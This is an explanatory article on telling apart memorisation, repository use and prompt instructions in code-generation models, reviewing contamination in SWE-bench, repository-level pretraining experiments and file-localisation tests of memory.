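# Telling skill with a repository from memory and prompting in code-generation models

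## Three sources of a correct answer: memory, repository and instructions

Code-generation models are large language models that write computer programs. They are trained on large amounts of text and source code, much of it public. Programmers now use them to write short functions and to add features and fix bugs in existing projects. Researchers usually judge a model by giving it programming tasks and counting how many of its answers work. This count doesn't show where a working answer came from, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model on a project that wasn't in its training data.

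A web application keeps track of projects and their tasks, and a programmer asks a model to add an endpoint, an address where other programs can send a request and get data back. The new endpoint, `GET /projects/<id>/tasks/<id>`, has to look up one task and return it. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment built around adding this endpoint. The code can return the task's identifier as a number (`"id": 1`) or as text (`"id": "1"`). Suppose the programs that call this application expect text, and the model writes the correct line, `"id": str(task.id)`.

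Perhaps the application is public, a later version of it was in the training data, and the model reproduced the line the real developers wrote. Perhaps the model opened the file that lists tasks, found `str(task.id)` there, and did the same. Or perhaps the programmer's request included the sentence "return identifiers as text". The code is identical in all three cases, so a test that accepts it in one will accept it in the others. The model may also write identifiers as text in every project, in which case it matches this application by luck. Such a habit is a default preference, which is the implementation a model chooses when neither the repository nor the instructions favour one.

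Parametric knowledge is what a model can state or write from its trained weights, with nothing relevant in the input. The context is the model's entire input when it answers, which may include files from the repository (the project's collection of code and related files). The prompt is the part of the context that people write for the model, such as the task and any rules for doing it. Context-dependent competence is the ability to produce better or more fitting code by using the repository supplied, including one the model has never seen.

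Most recent tests use a coding agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools to search, read, edit and test code. The agent fetches pieces of the repository instead of receiving all of it, so the software around the model, called a scaffold, also affects the score. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a custom scaffold that raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. A comparison between sources of knowledge therefore has to use the same scaffold throughout.

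The training cut-off is the date at which a model's training data is said to end, and contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in that data. If the stated cut-off is right, the model's weights cannot contain a fix written after it, but they can very often contain other code from the same project.

### Two test formats

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, the best-known test of isolated functions. For each of its 164 Python problems, the model receives the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should do, often with examples. One problem asks for `incr_list`, which adds 1 to every number in a list. The model writes the body, and a program runs it against an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand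 because their model had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, the main public host for source code, which already contained solutions to many published exercises.

They scored the results with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* of them pass, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

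where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all failures. With *k* = 1 the estimate reduces to *c*/*n*. Averaged over the tasks this is Pass@1, or simply the pass rate: the share of tasks whose tests pass on a single attempt.

HumanEval is an isolated evaluation with no surrounding project, so the model's correct answers come from its weights and the few lines in the prompt.

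*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on tasks from existing software projects. The researchers started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python repositories. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. On average, the repositories have about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, while the human-written reference fix, which papers call the gold patch, edits about 33 lines in one or two files.

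SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 of these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers helped screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, with three people judging each task. The model is given the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterward. A solution counts only if it passes both groups of tests, but it need not resemble the reference fix.

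In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of contamination, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Contamination is less of a drawback for studying memory, because a benchmark that models have probably seen is a good place to look for signs of memorization.

### What counts as memorisation

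Researchers use the word for at least three different things, and a good part of the disagreement about benchmarks comes from sliding between them.

The narrowest kind of memorization is verbatim recall of a fix, where the model can write out the reference fix, or a long stretch of it, word for word. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) describes exact reproduction as a prominent definition of memorization in the wider literature on language models.

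A model can also know part of a benchmark item, such as which file was at fault or roughly what the repair did, without being able to recite the solution. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades recall in roughly this way, from naming the affected files or symbols, through describing the logic of the repair, to reproducing concrete lines of the patch or its tests. Even the lowest grade of recall helps on a benchmark, because finding the right place in 3,000 files is a large part of the work and a model that already knows the place can skip the search.

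A model can also have repository familiarity, which is knowledge of a project's names, layout and habits gained in training, without remembering the answer to a particular problem. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a framework for building websites, and Brand and Denain think models have probably met its architecture and style conventions in training. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) count this familiarity as a form of memorisation too. They call it repository-bias memorisation, as distinct from instance-specific memorisation, which concerns single benchmark problems.

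Some of the advantage a model gets from familiarity seems fair. A developer who has worked with Django for years is faster in it because she knows where the login code is and which helper function to call, and nobody would discount her work for that. Liang and colleagues concede that models legitimately learn coding patterns in training, which is one reason they find memorisation hard to measure directly. But familiarity with one project doesn't show that a model will do well on others. Brand and Denain point out that most software engineers work on closed-source code that no public model has seen. A model's knowledge of Django's file layout is of little use to them. So the same score can be reasonable evidence that a model is good at Django but poor evidence that it is good at reading an unfamiliar codebase.

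Different controls rule out different kinds of memory. Testing a model on a new issue from an old repository rules out verbatim recall and knowledge of the item, but not familiarity with the repository. Only a repository absent from the model's training data rules out all three.

### Measuring the gain from context

The obvious way to find out what the repository contributes is to take it away. Let P(correct | task) be the probability of a correct answer when the model has the task description and nothing else, a set-up called the closed-book condition. Let P(correct | task, repository) be the same probability when the model can also read the project. Then

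gain from context = P(correct | task, repository) − P(correct | task).

In practice, each probability is estimated with a pass rate. The difference is a better measure than the raw score because it excludes what the model could do anyway.

How much a repository helps depends on which parts of it reach the model. Jimenez and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Claude 2. On the same repositories, the model resolved 1.96% of issues with files chosen by keyword search and 4.8% with the files that the reference fix edits. It resolved 5.9% when the researchers cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. A small gain can mean that the model uses code poorly or that it never received the right code.

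A more awkward problem is that the repository may only cue a memory, just as many people cannot recite the second verse of a song until they hear the first. Liang and colleagues tested for something similar. They gave models only the lines of a file just before the faulty code, with no description of the fault. Some of the continuations matched the reference fix exactly, even though nothing in those lines identifies the bug. A model that recalls a fix only when cued would fail in the closed-book condition and succeed with the repository open, and the whole difference would be counted as the effect of context under the formula.

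Two further requirements deal with this. First, the gain must survive in an unfamiliar repository, where there is no memory to cue. The project can be private, newer than the training cut-off, or a familiar one in disguise, with its names and layout changed but its behaviour kept the same. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* uses disguised projects. Second, the output must change when the repository's content changes. If somebody rewrites the existing handlers (the functions that answer requests) to return numbers instead of text, a model that reads them should switch to numbers too.

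A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other. It might gain in an unfamiliar repository only because the list of files showed which web framework the project uses, and it then wrote its usual code for that framework. It has used the repository a little but has not followed the project's practices. A model might also copy a visible convention in a project it knows well while relying on memory for everything harder.

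### An example with invented numbers

In this hypothetical experiment, whose figures are all invented, researchers test a model on 500 tasks like the endpoint above, all from one public web application. An answer is correct if it fetches the right data and returns it in the project's own format. The researchers run each task with and without the repository, and with and without an instruction that states the format. They then repeat every run with the project's terms renamed in both the task description and the code.

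| What the model receives | Pass rate without the instruction | Pass rate with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Task only, original names | 30% | 55% |
| Task and original repository | 70% | 78% |
| Task only, disguised names | 20% | 45% |
| Task and disguised repository | 50% | 70% |

In the column without the instruction, context adds 70 − 30 = 40 points in the original repository and 50 − 20 = 30 points in the disguised one. The 30-point gain is the best evidence in the table for context-dependent competence, because the disguised repository has no familiar names for the model to rely on. The 10-point difference between the two gains is what one would expect if the original files had been cueing the model's memory.

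The disguise also lowers the closed-book score, from 30% to 20%. The lost 10 points came from recognising the project by the wording of the task alone. The remaining 20% comes from general programming skill and from cases where the model's default preference happens to match the project. The plain context gain cannot show this drop, because it subtracts the closed-book score.

The lost points may not reflect memory, because good names carry information and disguised code may be harder to understand. Djiré and colleagues raise a related worry about their own method, which makes small changes to a model's input and checks whether performance falls. A fall can reflect either memorisation or a gap in the model's knowledge. A reasonable check is to apply the same disguise to a project newer than the cut-off. If scores drop there too, that part of the loss is not due to memory.

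The instruction adds 25 points on its own (30% to 55%) but only 8 when the model also has the original repository open. If the contributions added up, the model with both would score 30 + 40 + 25 = 95%, but it scores 78%. They overlap because the existing handlers already show the format that the instruction describes, and a model needs to learn it only once. There is therefore no single number of points that belongs to the repository, which adds 40 if it comes first and 23 if it comes after the instruction.

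The repository and an instruction can also help more together than their separate effects would predict. Suppose the instruction were "use the project's own permission check". Without the repository, the model doesn't have the check's name, so the instruction might add nothing to the 30%. With the repository, the instruction might raise 70% to 85%, because the model then has both the name and the instruction to use it.

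Chance matters for the smaller differences. If each pass rate comes from one run of the 500 tasks and the runs are independent, the 8-point difference has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so it is probably real. With 100 tasks, the standard error would be about 6 points, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

The table still does not show whether the model follows what it reads. To test that, the researchers need tests that accept either format, as those of Zhu and colleagues do, so that the model's choice of format doesn't affect its score. Suppose the model's code returns text in 90% of its answers when the existing handlers return text, and the researchers then rewrite the handlers to return numbers. If the share of text answers drops to 5%, the model is taking the format from the handlers. If it drops only to 85%, the format came from somewhere else, and memory and default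 preference are the likely sources.

### Two opposite errors

A benchmark score can overstate skill when some of the correct answers come from memory, which won't help on the next project. Most discussion of contamination concerns this error, but memory is not its only cause. JetBrains Research's *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* tested public models whose makers had tuned them for SWE-bench on other work in Django: writing a method from its description, finishing a half-written method, and restoring a damaged one. It also tested them on self-contained competition problems. Compared with the models they were built from, the tuned models got worse more often than they got better, and none improved on all four tests. If the tuning had taught a general skill with repositories, or even just a better knowledge of Django, some of it should have shown in these results. Either memory of benchmark items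 or narrow practice at one format of work would explain the result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

A score can also understate skill, and one cause is a faulty test. OpenAI describes an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, which reports that a function ignores one of its settings. To pass the hidden test, a model must produce a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the model cannot see. A model that understands the issue and the code perfectly will almost certainly fail, while one that remembers the wording will pass. Because a bad test can penalize skill and reward memory, fixing the tests changes how much the score reflects each, as well as the average score.

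The other cause is harder to notice, because every test in the benchmark may be sound. A test can only measure what the task gives the model a chance to do. Someone who joins a software team learns to look for an existing helper before writing a new one, to handle errors as the neighbouring files do, and to put code where colleagues will expect it. `incr_list` has no neighbouring files, so a model that has learned all of these habits and one that has learned none can write the same one-line answer and receive the same mark on HumanEval.

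## Training on whole repositories, and why single-function tests miss its effect

A model that looks for an existing helper before writing a new one must have learned the habit in training. Researchers can check whether isolated tests miss such habits by training two copies of a model on the same code, one with the files separated and one with each project's files kept together, then comparing the copies on isolated functions and on tasks that need the rest of a project. If keeping projects together raises the score on project tasks but doesn't change the score on isolated functions, then a score like HumanEval's understates what the model has learned. Several teams have run parts of this experiment since 2023, but together they don't quite cover all of it.

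### How files become training sequences

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in huge amounts of text. The model processes this text in sequences of limited length and can't use anything outside the current sequence, so developers have to decide which files to put together. The simplest method is to shuffle all the files and pack them one after another, which may place part of a web application between unrelated files, such as a sorting exercise and a card game.

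Suppose the task-tracking application has a file `models.py`, which gives every task a field called `owner_ref`, and a file `handlers.py`, which uses that field. If the model is trained on `handlers.py` alone, it has no way to infer the field's name. It will probably predict `owner` or `owner_id`, and training can only correct the error by making `owner_ref` more likely, which doesn't help in other projects. If `models.py` comes earlier in the same sequence, the model can find the name there, and training reinforces looking back for it. That skill should carry over to projects the model wasn't trained on.

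Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Coder*, automated this ordering for a family of open models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which they trained on 2 trillion tokens. Their program searches each file for statements such as `import` in Python or `include` in C, which show that one file depends on another. It counts how many other files each file depends on, places the file with the lowest count next, lowers the counts of the files that depend on it, and repeats. Choosing the lowest count, instead of requiring a count of zero as the textbook version of this sort does, keeps the program from getting stuck when two files import each other. The program then joins the sorted files into one training sample, with a comment at the top of each file giving its path, so the sample also shows the project's layout. *Every Sample Matters* (2025) refines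 this method by parsing the code to find imports instead of matching text patterns.

### Two early comparisons

To measure the effect of the ordering, Guo and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the change in performance. They trained a version of their 6.7-billion-parameter model on single files only and compared it with the normal version on CrossCodeEval. In this 2023 benchmark, a model fills gaps in Python, Java, TypeScript or C# code, and the gaps were chosen to require information from another file. The benchmark's repositories date from March to June 2023 and the training data from before February 2023, so memory of those projects should not have helped. A keyword search supplied both versions with up to 512 tokens from other files.

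The repository-trained model reproduced the original code exactly in 16.14% of the Python cases, compared with 16.02% for the model trained on single files. The corresponding figures were 17.72% and 16.64% in Java, 14.03% and 13.23% in TypeScript, and 16.23% and 14.48% in C#. Guo and colleagues take the differences in the last three languages as evidence that repository-level pretraining works, but these are small, at most 1.8 points, and in Python there is practically no difference. Supplying the retrieved code at test time added much more, between 4 and 11 points, to the repository-trained model's scores.

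The whole input was only 2,048 tokens long, so it may have held too little of each project for the training to help. But better handling of long inputs can't explain much of a gain on inputs this short. The ablation can't support any claim about isolated tests, because it includes no scores from them. The normal model solves 49.4% of HumanEval's Python problems, but Guo and colleagues give no HumanEval figure for the version trained on single files.

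A year earlier, Shrivastava, Kocetkov and colleagues (2023), in *RepoFusion*, had instead taken an existing model, CodeT5, with 220 million parameters, and trained it to combine snippets from across a repository. The training data contained about 436,000 gaps in code from 100 Java projects. Each gap ran from a random point in a line to the end of that line. For every gap, the model received many snippets from imported files, files with similar names and the rest of the current file. It encoded each snippet separately, along with the two lines on either side of the gap, then used all the encodings together to write the missing code.

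With 2,048 tokens of input, RepoFusion filled 65.96% of the gaps in 50 other projects exactly, compared with 48.89% for the model it started from. With 4,096 tokens, the figures were 70.38% and 49.97%. RepoFusion reached 77.32% with 24,576 tokens.

These gains of 17 and 20 points are hard to interpret because the starting model also had less useful input. It received only the current file, while RepoFusion received code from other files too. The researchers had also trained the starting model further on Java code before the comparison, but only to continue a text, not to fill a gap with text on both sides. Training to fill gaps helps considerably by itself. SantaCoder, a larger model trained this way, went from 39.51% to 56.78% when the researchers gave it the code after the gap. StarCoderBase, about 70 times RepoFusion's size, reached 79.79% on part of the test with the current file alone.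 Its training data was a later version of the public code collection that the test projects came from, so it may have memorized some of them. Shrivastava and colleagues' main results all concern line completion and include no isolated-function score, so they cannot support the claim about isolated tests either.

### Longer inputs or project structure?

Whole projects are long, so developers who train on them usually increase the model's maximum input length at the same time. Guo and colleagues extended theirs to about 16,000 tokens. A model might then do better on projects because it can take in more code, even if it hasn't learned how the parts of a project fit together.

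Sapronov and Glukhov (2025), in *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, pulled the two apart. They work at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and they used OpenCoder, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, no repository-level training and a limit of 4,096 tokens. To raise the limit to 16,384 they changed the model's rotary position embedding (RoPE), the method by which it keeps track of how far apart two tokens are. RoPE treats the vectors that the model compares as pairs of numbers and rotates each pair according to the token's position. For two tokens *n* positions apart, pair *i* differs by an angle of

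*n* · θ^(−2*i*/*d*),

where *d* is the length of the vector and θ is a constant called the base frequency. OpenCoder's θ was 10,000. For the middle pair (*i* = *d*/4) the angle is then *n*/100, so a model trained on 4,096 tokens has met angles up to about 41 radians. Tokens 16,384 positions apart would produce 164 radians, far outside its experience. Sapronov and Glukhov raised θ to 500,000, which makes the angle about *n*/707 and brings the longest distance down to 23 radians. But every familiar distance now has an unfamiliar angle, and the model needs some retraining to get used to it.

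They retrained it on up to 1 billion tokens from 1,640 Python repositories, varying what came before the file being learned. They then tested each version by having it write the next line of a file in a project they had kept out of the training data. The table gives the percentage of lines that were exactly correct, counting only lines that use something declared elsewhere in the project.

| Retraining | Current file only, 4K tokens | With nearby files, 4K tokens | With nearby files, 16K tokens |
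|---|---|---|---|
| None, original θ | 26.4 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| None, raised θ | 13.5 | 16.6 | 9.8 |
| Single files, original θ | 26.2 | 36.4 | 0.0 |
| Single files, raised θ | 25.9 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Random tokens before each file, raised θ | 26.0 | 36.2 | 44.5 |
| Most distant project files before each file, raised θ | 25.8 | 36.5 | 47.9 |
| Nearest project files before each file, raised θ | 26.2 | 37.0 | 48.8 |

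Nearly all of the improvement on long inputs comes without any repository data. Retraining on single files with the raised θ lifts the score from 0 to 45.2 using only 72 million tokens. The same retraining without the change to θ leaves the score at zero. These results support Sapronov and Glukhov's conclusion that the improvement comes mainly from adapting to the longer input through the new position encoding, and that the choice of files contributes only marginally. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size whose repository-level training took roughly 300 billion tokens, scores 48.5 on the same test.

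Training on project files adds 3.6 points over training on single files. Long sequences alone don't explain this, because putting random tokens before each file adds nothing. Most of the gain remains even with the most distant files in the project, so placing the relevant files first seems to matter little. The 0.9-point difference between the nearest and most distant files comes from one saved model each, and it shrinks to 0.4 when the training error covers the whole sequence. No version used real files from a different project, so the 3.6 points could come from the project's own code or from any long stretch of sensible text.

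The results in the middle column are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that models must train on whole repositories to learn to use them. Before any retraining, OpenCoder gained 10 points when given nearby files within its original context limit, and training with project files raised that score only from 36.6 to 37.0. Single files also define things at the top and use them further down, which may be enough to teach a model to use earlier code.

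In the current-file column, all the retrained versions score about 26, while their scores on long inputs range from 0 to 48.8. A test that withheld the rest of the project would have missed this difference. However, the study has no test like HumanEval, where a model writes a function from its description, which is a different task from completing a line in the middle of a file. Most of what the current-file test misses here is the ability to read a long input, which is useful but is not knowledge of how projects work.

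### Training on the code that calls a function

Another way to deal with the length problem is to use short training examples. In *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of functions, one of which calls the other. They extracted 235,460 called functions from 800 Python repositories. Each training example contained the called function's first line, its description and the body of one caller, and the model had to write the called function. Examples averaged 596 tokens. They continued training three existing models, with 60 million, 220 million and 0.5 billion parameters, and named the resulting models CallerGen. For comparison, they also trained each model on the same data with the callers removed.

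The code that calls a function can clarify a vague description of it. One tested function, `split_fd`, has the description "Split a file descriptor into read and write ends". (A file descriptor is the number an operating system uses to refer to an open file.) But the calling code uses the first returned value as a number and the second as the original object. A baseline model tried to return a reading end and a writing end and failed, while CallerGen returned the values the calling code needed.

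Liu and colleagues tested both versions on CoderEval, a benchmark with 230 Python tasks, and on their own CallerEval, with 263 tasks from repositories outside the training data. The table shows how many percentage points training with callers added to the pass rate. Every prompt included the function's first line and description.

| Model | Benchmark | Gain with caller withheld at test | Gain with caller supplied at test |
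|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | CoderEval | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 60 million | CallerEval | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 220 million | CoderEval | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 220 million | CallerEval | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 billion | CoderEval | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 billion | CallerEval | 2.9 | 10.7 |

In five of the six rows, a test without the caller shows only a fraction of the gain. In the last row, for the largest model on CallerEval, the pass rate goes from 11.03% to 13.92% without the caller and from 12.13% to 22.81% with it. With 263 tasks, each difference has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so chance could explain the 2.9-point gain but is unlikely to explain the 10.7-point one. The 220-million-parameter model on CallerEval is an exception that deserves some weight, because the test without the caller shows nearly all of its gain.

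Extra text doesn't explain the result. When the researchers replaced the caller with an unrelated snippet of similar length, the largest model's score fell to 11.86%, lower than with no caller. The model still scored 21.79% when they renamed identifiers in the caller and rewrote it without changing its behaviour.

In this comparison, however, the models trained without callers had never seen the marker that introduces the caller's code, so they may have failed partly because the format was new to them. CallerGen had practised exactly the task in the test. A pair of functions is also a very small piece of a repository, so the result shows that training can teach a model to use one kind of project information, but it does not establish the value of dependency-ordered repositories.

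### Tests that need the rest of the project

CrossCodeEval and RepoBench, both from 2023, test short completions. RepoBench has three tasks: finding the relevant code in other files, predicting the next line, and doing both in succession. This separates failures to find the relevant code from failures to use it. RepoBench takes its tasks from public repositories, which some models may have memorised.

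In *RECUBE*, Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) set a much larger task on newer code. They chose 20 popular GitHub repositories created after January 2025, the latest training cut-off among the models they tested, and divided them into 40 groups of files that each do one job. From each group they took up to 10 central Python files, 366 in all. To make a task, they removed the import statements from one of these files and replaced the body of every function with a line that raises an error. They kept the function names, inputs and any descriptions, as well as all the other files in the group. The model has to rebuild the file from these, the project's documentation and its list of software packages. This material averages 71,000 tokens. More than half of the target files have no descriptions, so the model often has to infer what a function does from how other files use it.

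Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the 10,785 tests after analysing how the project's code calls the missing functions, and the researchers checked that the original files pass them. About 59% of the tests imitate how other files use the file being tested, and the rest check its internal workings. A model's strict pass rate is the share of files for which it passes every test, while its average pass rate gives partial credit.

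In the March 2026 version, GPT-5 has the highest strict pass rate among models that received all the material at once, at 37.57%, and its average pass rate is 60.43%. GPT-5 Mini follows with a strict rate of 33.43%, then Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29.56%, and the other five models score between 18.66% and 25.69%. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores are little help in judging how hard the benchmark is now. GPT-5 passed all the tests of internal workings for 45.65% of files, and all the tests that imitate other files for 35.37%.

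Hong and colleagues also ran GPT-5 Mini as a coding agent that explored the project with ordinary shell commands, and its strict pass rate was 31.22%. The rate rose to 38.78% when the agent had tools that pointed it to the files that call the missing code. This suggests that the score depends on what the model reads in the project, although the tools also included a syntax checker, which may have helped.

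ReCUBE is useful for studying skills that isolated tests leave out, but all four of its settings make the repository available, so it has no closed-book condition. A capable model could rebuild some functions from their names and inputs alone. Finding out how many would require a run that supplies only the emptied file. The benchmark also compares finished models whose training differs in many ways, so it can't show that repository data caused any of their differences.

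### How much isolated scores understate

Liu and colleagues provide the best support for the claim, because they varied the training and tested the models both with and without project code. Their test without callers gives a model a function's first line and description, much as HumanEval does. It usually understates the benefit of the training, by a factor of three to ten in the five rows where the gains on the two tests clearly differ. It rarely misses the benefit entirely, because training on callers seems to make models somewhat better at writing functions in general, and an isolated test can detect that.

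The case is much weaker for whole repositories in dependency order. Guo and colleagues found a gain of less than 2 points on project tasks, and Sapronov and Glukhov found 3.6 points on long inputs and under 1 point on short ones, so an isolated test may not miss much. Researchers could settle the question by training one model on the same tokens in both arrangements, with the same position encoding and sequence length, then reporting results on HumanEval and a project test with and without the repository.

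Size may also matter, since none of the models in these training comparisons had more than 6.7 billion parameters. GPT-5.2-Codex, a far stronger model that Liu and colleagues used as a reference but didn't train, rose from 24.55% to 32.55% on CallerEval when it could see the caller. The smallest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 billion parameters, fell from 9.13% to 6.16% on the same tasks. Stronger models evidently learn to use a caller without this particular training, and their scores on functions alone don't measure that skill either.

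## Naming the faulty file without seeing the repository

Testing a model without the repository can show what it already knows about a project, but not how well it uses the project's code. Bug reports usually describe what went wrong but not where in the code. If a model reads only the report and still names the file that the developers changed, it must have got the name from its training or from clues in the report. *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, which Liang and colleagues presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2026, is based on this inference.

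The first task gives the model the name of the repository and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files. The model has to write out its reasoning and then give the path of one file that needs changing. An answer counts only if it exactly matches the path of a file in the reference fix. When the fix changes several files, matching any one of them is enough.

In the second task, the model receives only the issue and the name of a function, and it has to write that function as it appears in the repaired code. Liang and colleagues score the result by how many runs of five consecutive tokens it shares with the published code. This measure is strict, since a model that copied the code but changed every fifth token would score zero even though four-fifths of its tokens matched. Any function that works correctly will share some text with the published one, so a single score means little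 without a comparison to the score on code that the model is less likely to remember.

### What a bug report gives away

Liang and colleagues use issue 10297 of scikit-learn as an example. A user tried to turn on the `store_cv_values` option in the `RidgeClassifierCV` class and got an error because the class didn't accept it. The reference fix changes `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`.

The bug report's title refers to the class as `linear_model.RidgeClassifierCV`. Python import names normally follow the folders on disk, so the title reveals the folder `linear_model/`, and anyone who has used scikit-learn knows that its code sits in a folder called `sklearn`. For a class that begins with "Ridge", the obvious guess for the filename is `ridge.py`. A Python programmer could therefore arrive at the correct path, `sklearn/linear_model/ridge.py`, without ever having opened the folder. She might even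 do better than someone who knows the current project well, because the developers have since renamed the file `_ridge.py`.

To deal with such clues, Liang and colleagues also report a filtered accuracy, which uses simple rules to leave out every issue whose text contains a file path or an import statement. The filter removes 135 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. These are easy ones, as the scores of OpenAI's o3 with and without them imply that it named a correct file for about 92% of the 135.

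The scikit-learn report includes a short program with an import line, so the filter should remove it. If the user had left out the program and written only that `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects the option, the issue would pass the filter, but the file would be almost as easy to guess. Filtered accuracy therefore still includes issues that imply the path without stating it.

### Scores by model and benchmark

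Liang and colleagues gave the first task to ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using six sets of issues. The first two are SWE-bench Verified and a random sample of 200 issues from the rest of SWE-bench. The third contains 344 newer issues from three SWE-bench projects: Django, scikit-learn and the symbolic mathematics library SymPy. The fourth contains about 155 early issues from two popular projects outside SWE-bench, pandas (which handles tables of data) and PyTorch (which trains neural networks). The last two are 39 tasks from RefactorBench, which require restructuring code instead of repairing it, and a few dozen issues from C# projects.

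With no filter, o3 scores highest on SWE-bench Verified, at 76%, followed by Claude 4 Opus at 73%. The weakest of the ten models still reaches 60%. On pandas and PyTorch, o3 falls to 55% and Claude 4 Opus to 56%. Liang and colleagues' abstract gives 53% as the ceiling for outside projects, slightly below these results. On newer issues from SWE-bench's projects, the models score between 43% and 59% in their chart, but their text gives the range as 50% to 68%.

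The table gives the filtered accuracy in percent.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Rest of SWE-bench | Newer issues, same projects | pandas and PyTorch | RefactorBench | C# projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 51 | 31 | 34 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 59 | 35 | 44 | 44 | 12 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63 | 61 | 45 | 36 | 26 | 18 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 66 | 65 | 47 | 44 | 50 | 25 |
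| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 51 | 58 | 35 | 40 | 26 | 7 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 52 | 52 | 36 | 35 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 50 | 32 | 32 | 39 | 10 |
| o3-mini | 60 | 54 | 40 | 31 | 23 | 7 |
| o4-mini | 58 | 55 | 39 | 35 | 31 | 9 |
| o3 | 70 | 63 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 18 |
| Average | 58.5 | 56.8 | 39.0 | 37.7 | 32.7 | 12.1 |

Liang and colleagues attribute these differences to two kinds of memory. They infer instance-specific memorisation from the lower scores on newer issues from the same projects, since a model relying only on general knowledge of Django should do as well on a new Django issue as on an old one. They infer repository bias from the low scores on pandas and PyTorch, which were almost certainly in the training data. On their reading, the models have learned SWE-bench's dozen projects unusually well without becoming good at popular Python projects in general.

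The first reading fits the table better than the second. If models had a large advantage in SWE-bench's projects, it should help with new Django issues too, and models should score well above their results on pandas and PyTorch issues. On average they score only 1.3 points higher. Nearly all of the drop is between the issues SWE-bench collected and later issues from the same repositories. The standard error of that difference is about 4 points for a single model, so chance can't explain an average gap of nearly 20 points.

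There is also little sign that models remember the 500 curated issues in SWE-bench Verified better than the rest of the benchmark. Liang and colleagues say that every model does better on Verified than on the other SWE-bench issues, but after filtering, four of the ten models do not. Whatever helps the models seems to help with SWE-bench's older issues in general.

Scores on the function task, which eight of the models took, show a similar drop outside SWE-bench. Claude 4 Opus reproduced 35.0% of the five-token runs on SWE-bench Verified and 28.9% on the rest of SWE-bench, but only 18.3% on newer issues from the same projects, close to its 17.7% on pandas and PyTorch. Most models scored far lower. The two versions of GPT-4o got 14.1% and 12.8% on Verified, and o3-mini got 3.6%. But o3-mini named the right file for 60% of the filtered issues, so a model can evidently locate a bug without being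 able to reproduce the code around it.

Liang and colleagues also compared what the models wrote with the faulty version of each function. On SWE-bench Verified, all eight models' output was closer to the repaired code than to the faulty code. Claude 4 Opus scored 35.0% for similarity to the repaired code and 28.8% for the faulty code. On the newer issues, six of the eight came closer to the faulty code, including Claude 4 Opus, which scored 18.3% for the repaired code and 20.3% for the faulty code. One would expect this pattern from models whose training data included the older fixes but, for the newer issues, mostly the code before the fix. Clues in the issue report explain it less easily than they explain the file-naming scores. But a model that works out the correct repair will also write something closer to the published one, so part of the difference could come from Verified's issues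 being easier to solve.

### What the controls leave open

Apart from the filter, Liang and colleagues compared the number of source files and the length of the issues to check whether the benchmarks were equally hard. SWE-bench Verified averages 764 files and 451 tokens of issue text, and the C# set is close, with 717 files and 586 tokens. RefactorBench has larger repositories and instructions of only about 15 tokens, so Liang and colleagues acknowledge that its low scores are weak evidence. The comparison doesn't cover pandas or PyTorch, the main projects used to argue for repository bias.

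Reports of similar length can also differ in the clues they give. A class name in a Python report often identifies a folder, as in the scikit-learn example, while C# lets developers group classes under names that need not match the folders. This difference alone could explain much of the sharp drop on C#. The pandas and PyTorch issues are the earliest available, and young projects move their files around, so a model that gave today's path for an old bug would get no credit. For SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, people removed vague issues to create the dataset.

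The content of a bug report also affects whether models can fix the bug. *BenchChecker* (2026), an assessment of bug-fixing benchmarks, describes 61 bugs that models fixed, 35 of which had reports containing a specific case that triggers the bug. In 25 failures where the models had not seen the fix, none of the reports explicitly hinted at the solution.

The newer issues postdate the collection of SWE-bench in 2023, but several of the models came out in 2025, so their training data may also include some of the newer fixes. Django supplies 53% of the newer issues and SymPy 35%, while nine of SWE-bench's twelve projects supply none, so the mix of projects has changed along with the date.

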